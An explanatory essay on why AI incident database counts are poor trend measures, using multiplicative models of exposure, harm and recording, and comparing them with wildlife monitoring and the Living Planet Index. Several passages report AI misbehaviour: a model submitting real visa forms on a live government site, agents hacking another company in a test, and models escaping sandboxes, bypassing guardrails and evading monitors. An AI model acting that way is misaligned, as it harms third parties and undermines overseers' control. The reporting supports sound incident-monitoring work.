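# Trends in AI incident databases when reporting effort is uneven, and what biodiversity monitoring teaches about correcting them

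## What a count of AI incidents measures

An AI incident database is a public register of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. These events, called *incidents*, range from robotaxi collisions and wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match to deepfake scams and lawsuits over chatbot users who killed themselves. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, so the editors can list an event without believing the allegation, and they do not rule on every factual claim. Researchers and officials use these registers to learn how AI systems fail. Many people also read the yearly totals as a trend, which is much harder to justify.

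The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, which human editors review. By September 2026 it had reached incident number 1697. The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to find incidents and hazards in each day's news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In early December 2026 the OECD reported that AIM held about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

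The most quoted series is the AIID's yearly total, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes in its annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and puts the total at under 100 a year until 2022. The security firm RockCyber cites a similar rise of 56% from 2023 to 2024. AIM's numbers are larger and also rising, with a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

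People usually read the rise in recorded incidents as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous. A United Nations University page quotes the jump from 233 to 362 under a heading about trust failing to keep pace with benchmark scores. Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) used an earlier version of the same data to show that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer. Trade-press writers tend to emphasize deployment instead. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the growth to the broader presence of AI systems in real-world settings, and CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) denies that the curve is an artefact of media attention. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth, however, that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

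Some evidence from the OECD supports Atherton. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about AIM, reports that the number of incidents is rising while their rate relative to all AI-related news events stays stable. On AIM's own page, the OECD writes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Either pattern could arise because the press is writing more about AI or because more AI use is producing more news of every kind, good and bad, so this evidence doesn't settle the argument.

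### Three factors in one number

Danger, deployment and media attention can all push the count up, and their effects multiply:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

*Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as conversations, users or miles driven. The *harm rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. The *recording probability* is the chance that an incident ends up in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and warns that raw counts from any source mix them.

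Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations in a year, ten in every million lead to an incident, and one incident in ten reaches the database. There are then 1,000 incidents and 100 entries. The next year, use triples to 300 million conversations, and a safer model halves the incident rate to five per million. More reporters cover the subject, so the share of incidents recorded rises from 10% to 14%. Now there are 1,500 incidents, and the database gains 210 entries.

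The count has gone up 2.1-fold (3 × 0.5 × 1.4), though each conversation is half as risky as before. It doesn't measure the 50% rise in actual incidents, which somebody planning crisis services would want to know, or the harm rate, which fell and would matter to somebody deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot.

Harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm may have become more numerous even as their share of conversations fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 (60%) and 4 million in 2025 (a third). Over the same two years, the number of matching AIID entries rose from 2 to 12. The estimates are rough because they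 apply OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots, and the rise in entries starts from only two. The databases also mostly record deaths and lawsuits in this area, so the difference between a 1.7-fold rise in harmful conversations and a sixfold rise in entries is not a clean measure of better recording. Still, the number of harmful conversations, their share of the total and the number of database entries clearly did not move together.

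The published series can be taken apart in the same way, and the result is discouraging. Going from 233 to 362 is a 1.55-fold rise, and any three factors that multiply to 1.55 will produce it:

- If use and recording both stood still, AI became 55% more harmful per use.
- If the recording probability went from 10% to 15.5% and nothing else changed, exactly as many incidents occurred in 2025 as in 2024.
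- If exposure and recording grew as they did in the invented example, 3-fold and 1.4-fold, the harm rate fell by 63%.

Nothing in the series favors one of these over the others.

The identity assumes that each incident produces at most one entry. AIM often violates this assumption because it can split one story into several entries and includes articles about general patterns. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a US subset of AIM for chatbot self-harm cases, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The arithmetic still holds for a database like that, but the last factor is better understood as the average number of entries per incident, which can exceed one.

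### A falling count with a constant harm rate

Entries can also fall while incidents rise. Suppose a year again starts from 1,000 incidents and 100 entries. Use then grows by 20%, the harm rate stays at ten per million, and the recording probability halves from 10% to 5%. Incidents rise to 1,200, but entries drop to 60. A regulator who had introduced a new rule that year would see a 40% decline in entries and might well credit the rule.

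Recording could weaken because editors cost money and journalists lose interest in harms that are no longer new. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) began a series of posts on the database's funding needs in January 2026. In Booth's article, Atherton warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise", and a newsroom that treats yet another deepfake scam as background noise will not report it.

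Booth reports that recorded incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination decreased in 2025 while the overall total rose. Systems may have discriminated less, or reporters may have moved on to newer stories about chatbots and delusions. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts AIM's news reports into 14 themes, also finds that some themes received a declining share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase, if other themes grow faster. Such declines warrant as much caution as the rise in the total, but readers tend to question them less.

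### When the bias cancels

Most caveats attached to the AIID series concern undercounting. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that incidents are likely undercounted, especially where media coverage is thin. This is surely right, and it ruins the count as a measure of how much harm occurs. It does not by itself ruin the trend. Write *E*, *h* and *p* for exposure, harm rate and recording probability, and divide the second year's count by the first year's:

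count₂ / count₁ = (E₂ / E₁) × (h₂ / h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

If *p* is the same in both years, the last ratio equals one, so a database that catches 2% of incidents every year gives the same trend, on average, as one that catches 60%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel between periods, which they note requires a fixed measurement protocol.

Once the recording probability cancels out, exposure times harm rate remains, which is the number of incidents that occurred. Estimating the harm rate still requires dividing by an estimate of use. A low recording probability also makes counts noisier, even when it is perfectly steady, because small counts vary more relative to their size. Out of 1,000 incidents, a database that records 2% will have about 20, and chance alone typically moves that count by 4 or 5, more than a fifth. A database that records 60% will have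 about 600, and chance typically moves that count by about 4%.

A changing *p* does not cancel, and even a small yearly change adds up. If the recording probability rises by 10% a year (for example, from 5% to 5.5% in the first year), the count grows 2.6-fold in a decade even though the number of incidents stays flat.

*p* has probably been changing. AIM replaced its older classification technique with language models in November 2024, and according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the team was still re-annotating earlier records to match. At the AIID, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) describes concentrated searches of Balkan and Southeastern European news for incidents the database had missed. The database added 109 incidents in those three months and 148 in the next three. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where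 Atherton had noticed some election deepfakes and then searched back through the local press. Six of these date from 2025, so adding them raised that year's total. Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred in a country.

A far larger jump came from outside the databases. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report on security incidents involving AI agents, shortly after OpenAI had spoken of dozens. The count rose because outsiders had learned more about what had already happened, not because the agents had become a thousand times worse. Most of these events are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many might not count as incidents, and a loose definition can inflate a total just as better recording can.

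### Why a total can mislead when every region is stable

The worldwide total can be misleading even if the database records a fixed percentage of incidents in each region. Suppose two regions have the same constant harm rate. Region A has a large press that the database's editors can read, and the database records 20% of its incidents. Region B has a small press that the editors can't read, and the database records 2%.

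| | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | All incidents | Entries in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 220 |
| Year 2, if use triples in B | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 260 |
| Year 2, if use triples in A | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 620 |
| Year 2, if use triples in B and falls by 30% in A | 700 | 3,000 | 3,700 | 200 |

The number of incidents doubles in both the second and third rows, but the database count rises by 18% when the growth is in B and 2.8-fold when it is in A. In the last row, incidents nearly double while the database count falls by 9%.

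The recording probability for the total is an average of the regional ones, weighted by where the incidents occur. In year 1 it is 11% (220 out of 2,000). It drops to 6.5% when use triples in B and rises to 15.5% when use triples in A. Editors and journalists have not changed what they do, but the weights have changed, so the probability no longer cancels when totals from different years are compared. Each region's entries still track that region's incidents. This is the reason for working with *strata*, groups such as one region and sector within which recording is treated as similar, before adding anything up.

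AI incident data look exposed to this problem. Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents, so fast adoption elsewhere would lower the average probability that an incident is recorded. The type of system involved matters as much as the place. An MIT incident tracker, which sorts AIID entries by type, shows that systems that generate video, voice or images have risen sharply since 2022 to around half of reported incidents, and that fraud's share grew every year from 2021 to 2025. If a celebrity deepfake is more likely to make the news than a faulty credit score, this shift raises the recorded count faster than the actual number of incidents. MIT calls the patterns indicative because reporting is voluntary.

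### Wildlife records and AI incidents

Ecologists faced these problems long before AI systems existed. Nobody can count every bird or butterfly in a country, and for well over a century much of the evidence has come from amateurs who wrote down what they saw. The number of sightings depends on how many animals there are, but also on how many people look, where they go and whether they report what they see. Sightings of a bird species can rise while its population declines if enough people take up birdwatching. Ecologists also had to turn such records into national and global trends that governments would act on. Their best-known attempt, the Living Planet Index of vertebrate populations, has drawn a long dispute over its data and methods. Mengesha and colleagues take their comparison from epidemiology, where case counts have the same problem.

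Ecologists distinguish two kinds of data. *Opportunistic records* are observations made without a sampling plan, such as a walker's report of a heron. *Structured monitoring* is observation at chosen places and times by a fixed protocol. For example, a volunteer walks the same route on set mornings each spring, for the same length of time, and writes down a zero when no heron appears. This keeps the recording probability roughly constant, so the bias may cancel out when counts are compared. The zeros also record that someone looked and saw no herons. Opportunistic records contain no zeros, so an area without herons on the map may have no herons or no walkers to report them.

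The AIID is opportunistic in this sense. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of its contributors submit incidents they come across while reading, so a country with no entries may have had no incidents, or contributors may not have read about them. Atherton searched systematically for incidents in the Balkans, but only for a few months, which makes counts from those months harder to compare with the region's earlier counts.

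AIM is a less obvious case because its software applies the same procedure to every article, every day, which resembles a fixed protocol. But the articles are opportunistic records that journalists made for their own reasons, and the OECD describes AIM as a "media discourse monitor". Using AIM is like reading other people's wildlife field diaries in a consistent way. Even if the method stays the same from year to year, the number of diaries and the interests of the people who keep them change.

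## How AI failures get into the databases and which are left out

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The chance that the database records it is the product of the six pass rates. The table lists the filters with invented pass rates for two years, each a share of the incidents that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Year 1 | Year 2 |
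|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 60% | 66% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes it as an AI failure | 50% | 55% |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 80% | 88% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 40% | 44% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 55% |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 90% | 99% |
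| **All six** | | **4.3%** | **7.7%** |

Suppose that of 1,000 incidents in year 1, people notice 600, connect 300 of those with AI and keep a record of 240. Reporters cover 96, the database picks up 48, and 43 fit its definition. In year 2 each pass rate is a tenth higher, a change small enough to go unnoticed at any single filter. The same 1,000 incidents now produce 77 entries, a rise of 77% (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). A rise of about 7.6% in each pass rate would be enough to produce the 55% increase in the AIID's total between 2024 and 2025. Decreases also compound, so if every pass rate fell by a tenth instead, entries would drop from 43 to 23.

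The largest false increases in the incident count come from filters that used to stop nearly everything. If a filter that passes 2% of incidents began to pass all of them, the count could rise fiftyfold, whereas a filter that already passes 90% can raise it by a ninth at most. Pass rates also tend to move together. A lawsuit attributes a harm to an AI system, puts it on record and makes it public, so a wave of lawsuits raises three pass rates at once.

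### Harms that nobody notices or blames on AI

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that will probably never reach a database. A lender in a non-English-speaking country uses a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Someone would have to compare many decisions to notice the pattern, and would have to know that a model made them to blame AI. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the system, and the evidence may be lost. When a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the death is noticed, attributed to AI and reported within a day or so, because there are witnesses, a police report and a regulator who will investigate.

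Databases built around events record slow harms poorly. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and another public register, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). They point out that both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to surface. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who help run the AIID, discuss harms that are spread over thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. The AIID lists some of these, but the editors consider them perhaps the hardest entries to analyze and compare.

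Detection can improve suddenly when people start looking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A database that dated these earlier incidents by discovery would show a burst of failures just after the Hugging Face attack, because developers had started checking more.

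Detection could also get worse. A shift from hosted to local models would lower the detection rate even if the large developers got better at finding their own failures. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can search its logs for failures, but nobody can do that centrally for an open model that people download and run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang report that users had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, about half of them for use in unconstrained environments. If such an agent deletes a small firm's accounts, the owner may be the only person who finds out.

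People can also become more or less likely to attribute an incident to AI. Those who have read about voice cloning are quicker to suspect it when a relative phones asking for money, so they attribute more scams to AI. Some of these suspicions will be wrong, but they can still become entries because the AIID lists allegations. But if a clone is so convincing that the victim never doubts it, the victim has no AI incident to report.

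The date of a harm can be as unclear as its cause. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It's unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm continued long afterwards, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor has no obvious year to assign the scandal to. The editor must also choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family, which changes the incident count for some year.

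Whether an AI failure gets recorded depends on whether anyone has a reason to keep evidence of it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that regulators published investigations of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Most AIID incidents have no such reports. For chatbots, the evidence is usually a saved conversation. If a company started deleting chats after 30 days, fewer incidents could be proven, even though its chatbot would be no safer.

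### Incidents known only to companies

AI companies notice, correctly attribute and thoroughly log many internal failures, but don't disclose them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the public learned about the agent break-ins of 2026 from independent researchers, the AI firms themselves, the companies whose systems the agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of these is a routine reporting channel that would catch a similar incident next year.

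Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that became public through the developer's own account. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models. Anyone counting incidents in September would have missed the episode, and later counts depend on whether it is treated as one incident or twenty.

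The largest number in circulation comes from Axios, where Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Incidents here were cases where a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources said these included bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. The total includes failed and successful attempts, in both internal tests and the real world. In some of the tests, staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave.

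A total like this depends heavily on how much a company tests. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial kind, in which it could not solve the task without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would yield 15,000 attempts and two million would yield 30,000, so a company that tests more looks worse even with the same escape rate.

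The Axios figure also shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as an incident. By September 2026 the AIID had recorded about 1,700 incidents in total. If its editors treated even 20,000 of these model actions as near harms and gave each an entry, the total would grow almost thirteenfold. Most of the actions are not known to have caused harm and would probably fail the AIID's test of an alleged harm or near harm, so the true number of incidents, as the databases define them, is not tens of thousands higher than the recorded number. Nobody outside the companies can work out from this report how much higher it is.

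US-listed companies have to tell investors about material events, meaning those important to a reasonable investor, so their filings may reveal incidents that the databases miss. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how many known AI failures appear in these filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the next 12 months.

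The researchers could identify only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in the companies' filings. For three more, the filings mentioned a related legal consequence. For 278, the company discussed the technology or the type of harm in general terms, and for the other 22 the search found nothing related. The researchers then read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents from these last two groups and found no disclosure that the search had missed.

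The study shows that company filings are a poor second source for AI incidents. Alphabet had 86 of the matched incidents and Meta had 81, and an investor who read only the filings would have recognized almost none of them. Companies tended to disclose incidents that had large financial effects or led to formal legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported effects of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. The companies were not hiding the 303 incidents missing from their filings, since all 307 were already public, and the study doesn't estimate how many incidents stay out of the AIID. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because a company has no general duty to mention an AI incident that isn't material.

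Disclosure could rise quickly. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers in October 2026 that they must disclose incidents immediately, and new reporting laws may also increase disclosure. It could also fall, because a company that gets bad press for being candid may say less next time. Either shift could affect incident counts more than any real change in how often the models misbehave.

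### How the AIID and AIM collect reports

After a report becomes public, the AIID relies on people to submit and review it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. A submission is usually a single article, and several articles can describe the same event, so these submissions produced only 1,460 incidents. Editors decide which submissions qualify and which describe the same incident.

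The named contributors average 40 submissions each, but very few submitted close to that number. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted one, and that the top submitters were current or former AIID editors. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Atherton had submitted 23% of them, and four named people together had submitted about half.

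With so few people, a change in one person's working hours can change the trend. Suppose a database gains 200 incidents a year and one contributor submits 50 of them. If she leaves and the others find 20 of those 50 anyway, the yearly total falls to 170, a drop of 15%. If she instead doubles her hours and finds another 40, the total rises by 20%. The effect is bigger for whatever she specializes in. If she was the only contributor who read Portuguese, the database could gain almost no incidents from Brazil in the year she left.

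*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the AIID's reduced intake in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to a true decline in incidents. The paper doesn't document what went wrong, which weakens the evidence. If this explanation is right, a growth rate measured from 2022 will be too high because it starts from an artificially low count.

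AIM uses software instead of contributors. It starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, AIM examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Before a new event is added, another model compares its summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and decides whether to merge them. The OECD's page says in one place that this yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it yields 30.

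On either figure, AIM rejects about 97% or more of the events it examines, so its count is very sensitive to small changes in the software. For example, if 20 of the day's 1,000 events were real incidents or hazards, and the models found 18 of them but also wrongly accepted 0.5% of the other 980, AIM would gain about 23 entries. If a new version wrongly accepted 1.5%, AIM would gain about 33 entries, a 43% increase caused by a change of one percentage point in the error rate.

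AIM's software has changed substantially. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method in use before November 2024. The older classifier looked for a sentence that linked two named entities, such as a company and its product, to an AI incident. It would have had trouble detecting an incident in an article about an unnamed lender's unnamed model. In validation tests, 89% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 90% of the real ones. Those scores are decent, but they are a poor guide to how many false entries AIM used to collect, because a test set contains a far larger share of incidents than the daily news does.

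The change may also affect language coverage. The older description refers to more than 150,000 English articles a day, and the current one refers to more than 150,000 news articles without naming a language. If AIM started covering more languages, countries whose press is not in English would show a rise in recorded incidents at that point.

The OECD's re-annotation of its older records should help, but it may not make the series consistent. If the team rechecks only the records that the old classifier collected, it can delete entries that never belonged in AIM, but it can't recover incidents that the classifier missed. The counts for the early years would then be too low, and the rise since then would look steeper than it was.

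### One event, several entries

AIM can count an incident more than once when news about it comes out slowly. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about the same incident often appear days, months or even years apart. A robotaxi crash in March might be in the news again in July, when a regulator releases its findings, and again the following year, when a lawsuit is settled. The merging step may catch some of these repeats, but if it misses both, one crash becomes three entries across two years. As more AI harms end up in court, the number of entries per incident will tend to grow, and so will AIM's total.

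Composite stories, which are articles about a pattern, such as a warning from a professional body or a feature on several cases, also add entries. The AIID's matches for chatbot self-harm rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found that six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests that elicited harmful responses from chatbots, and three were composites. Both matches for 2024 were individual cases. Individual cases therefore tripled, while total entries rose sixfold.

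Counting people harmed instead of entries makes this worse. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each entry, the AIID total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composites accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm.

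Grouping can also lower the count. Paeth and colleagues describe Russian disinformation campaigns that include many separate harmful acts but that journalists cover as one long story, so the AIID lists each campaign as one incident. For repeated failures, the editors have proposed a category called variants, which share the cause, system and type of harm of an incident already in the database. This is a sensible way to handle a chatbot that makes the same mistake for thousands of people, but in a count of incidents alone, a common failure will appear to level off as it becomes routine.

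The last filter is scope, which depends on each database's own definitions. The AIID counts near harms as incidents and has an entry for autonomous Uber cars that ran red lights. The OECD would call such an event a hazard if nobody was harmed. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so quoting the combined total as "incidents" overstates the number of incidents by 58%.

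Definitions also change. Before November 2024, AIM's working definition covered unexpected or unintended events that led to harm, potential harm or deviations from expected performance. Taken literally, this excludes a deepfake scam that went as the scammer intended and includes a harmless malfunction. The current definition covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so the scam now qualifies. Some of the apparent growth in deliberate misuse could come from this change, but it is hard to tell how much, because the old classifier was trained on examples and its output may not have matched the written definition closely.

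Editors make similar choices case by case. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. As far as anyone reports, the system worked normally and the officer misused it, so a stricter editor might have treated the case as police misconduct and left it out. Each such decision is defensible, but if editors become more willing to include these cases over the years, that change alone will raise the number of recorded incidents.

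### Which countries and companies appear

The databases cover regions very unevenly. African countries supplied about 1.3% of AIM's incidents and 4.2% of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Close to a fifth of the world's population lives in Africa. Iradukunda concludes that the databases underrepresent the continent because they depend on public reports and because monitoring of AI harms there is severely underdeveloped.

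This is plausible, but the low shares don't prove it. People in Africa may use AI less than people elsewhere, and with less use there would be fewer incidents to record. What matters is how Africa's share of the entries compares with its share of the incidents that occurred, which nobody knows. If *s* is the first share and *i* the second, the recording probability in Africa relative to the rest of the world is

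[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*i* / (1 − *i*)]

The next table applies this to three guesses at *i*. If *i* is 1, the database records African incidents as reliably as incidents elsewhere.

| Africa's true share of incidents | Relative recording probability, AIID | Relative recording probability, AIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 4.2% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.12 |

If Africa has 10% of the world's incidents, an African incident is 39% as likely as one elsewhere to reach the AIID, and 12% as likely to reach AIM. If Africa's true share is 1.3%, AIM has no regional bias and the AIID overrepresents Africa threefold. Both databases cover the same period, so unless their different definitions explain the whole gap, at least one of them is probably unbalanced. It isn't possible to tell which from the shares alone.

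Iradukunda also notes that most recorded African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other information harms, which are easier to discover than failures inside an institution. This is consistent with under-recording of other failures, but Africa is less unusual than it might seem, because systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents worldwide. The AIID also scans African fact-checking services, which look for fake videos and so will supply many of them. The harm rate provides a better argument for under-recording. Iradukunda cites research showing that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, and Africa has many such languages. If each use carries more risk there, Africa's share of incidents should be larger than its share of AI use.

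The chance that an AI incident in Africa gets recorded may also change. Iradukunda urges African researchers and journalists to document incidents and submit them to the AIID. If they do, the number of African entries will jump, as it did for Kosovo after Atherton searched the local press there.

Agarwal and Nene found a similar tilt toward the United States. Of the 905 incidents in the AIAAIC repository in May 2024, 46.9% concerned the US alone, 6.5% the UK, 5.9% China and 2.3% India. India has roughly a third as many entries as the UK, despite having about twenty times the population. The AIID had no country field, but its most common sources were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post, followed by Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC, all of which publish mainly in English. Bias alone doesn't explain the US figure, because many of the largest AI companies are American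 and Americans adopted their products early.

The AIID also captures some companies' failures more readily than others'. Tesla and Facebook each deployed the system in 6% of the incidents that Agarwal and Nene examined, Google in 4%, and Amazon and OpenAI in 3% each. Tesla's cars crash on public roads in front of witnesses, and Facebook's mistakes appear on millions of screens. A company that sells software for sorting job applications or insurance claims can fail just as often without any outsider seeing it. These figures are more than two years old and the ranking has probably changed, but the difference in visibility remains.

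### Media attention and loss of novelty

Both databases live mostly on news, so the number of articles about an incident affects its chance of inclusion. Suppose AIID contributors have a 5% chance of seeing and submitting any given article. If an incident gets *n* articles, the chance that they submit at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 5% for one article, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Richards and colleagues found that AIID incidents have between 1 and 58 reports each, so real differences in coverage are at least this wide. The formula overstates the effect of extra articles because it treats each one as a separate chance, while contributors tend to read the same outlets. Still, media attention alone can create a trend. If editors become more interested in AI and the typical incident gets ten articles instead of five, the capture rate under this formula rises by 77%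 with no change in the incidents.

By the same formula, databases capture a smaller share of incidents when a type of harm stops being news. The first lawyer to cite court cases that a chatbot had invented made international news, while the hundredth might get a paragraph in a local paper. If coverage falls from five articles per incident to one, the capture rate drops from 23% to 5%, and the recorded count can fall by more than three quarters even if lawyers cite invented cases as often as before.

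Chen and colleagues found what may be a case of this in the AIID. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects of its reports from 2015 to 2018. Reports about self-driving cars then kept growing, but those about robots declined significantly, which they interpret as a shift in journalists' focus. By 2019 attention had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 to ChatGPT and other generative AI. They had no independent count of robot accidents, so they can't rule out that robots became safer. But it seems unlikely that each type of AI became less harmful just as a newer one arrived.

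Rising attention can increase the share of incidents recorded for one harm in the same year that fading novelty reduces it for another. Suppose a new type of harm causes 100 incidents in each of two years, and the share recorded rises from 10% to 30% as reporters discover the subject. An older type grows from 1,000 incidents to 1,500, while the share recorded falls from 10% to 4%. Entries for the new harm triple, from 10 to 30, and entries for the old one fall from 100 to 60. A reader would conclude that the new harm is growing quickly and the old one is under control, even though incidents of the new harm haven't increased and incidents of the old one have grown by half. Total entries fall from 110 to 90 while total incidents rise from 1,100 to 1,600.

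In this example, adjusting the whole database for growing media interest in AI would lower the older harm's count even further and make the error worse. Each type of harm needs a separate adjustment, and each region probably does too.

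## What critics found wrong with the Living Planet Index

The Living Planet Index (LPI) tracks the average change in the size of vertebrate populations since 1970. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) manages it with the conservation organization WWF, which publishes the results every two years. The latest edition came out on October 8, 2026. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, across 35,803 populations of 5,790 species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The decline is 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 80% in Africa.

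Differences between editions of the Living Planet Index do not show how wildlife fared in the years between them. The 2022 edition reported a decline of 69% and the 2024 edition 73%. As Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, each edition uses a different set of populations, so the whole trend line changes, including its values for the 1980s. For example, the 2024 edition dropped non-native species, and the 2026 edition has 14% more African populations. AI incident series also change when editors add older cases, as the AIID's did after the search of Kosovo's local press.

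### From animal counts to an index

A population here means animals of one species monitored in one place over some period. The data can be counts of individuals, nests or breeding pairs, or a density. According to *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement* (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024), the team first removes duplicate surveys of the same animals and any single population that would noticeably change a global or regional trend by itself.

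The team then converts each population's record into yearly changes. If *N*ₜ is the population's size in year *t*, the change is

*d*ₜ = log₁₀(*N*ₜ / *N*ₜ₋₁)

A doubling gives +0.30 and a halving gives −0.30, so they cancel out. Most records have gaps. If a population has at least six counts, the team fits a smooth curve through them. Otherwise, it assumes a constant rate of change between one count and the next. A population counted only twice, at 100 in 1990 and 25 in 2000, therefore enters the index as a 13% decline in each of the ten years. The team also caps any one year's change at a tenfold rise or fall.

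Next, the team averages the yearly changes across all populations of a species, and then across all species in a group, such as land birds in the Neotropical realm (South and Central America). It combines the 57 groups by weighting each group by the number of species known to exist in it, and each realm by its share of species. It then gives land, freshwater and sea equal weight.

For land species in the Neotropics, the index weights reptiles and amphibians together at 0.484, birds at 0.387 and mammals at 0.127. If reptile and amphibian populations halved in one year and the others stayed level, the weighted average change in log10 abundance would be 0.484 × −0.301 = −0.146, a decline of about 29%. If the three groups counted equally, the decline would be 21%.

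The last step chains the years together. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and each year's value is the previous one multiplied by that year's average change:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ × 10^(average *d*ₜ)

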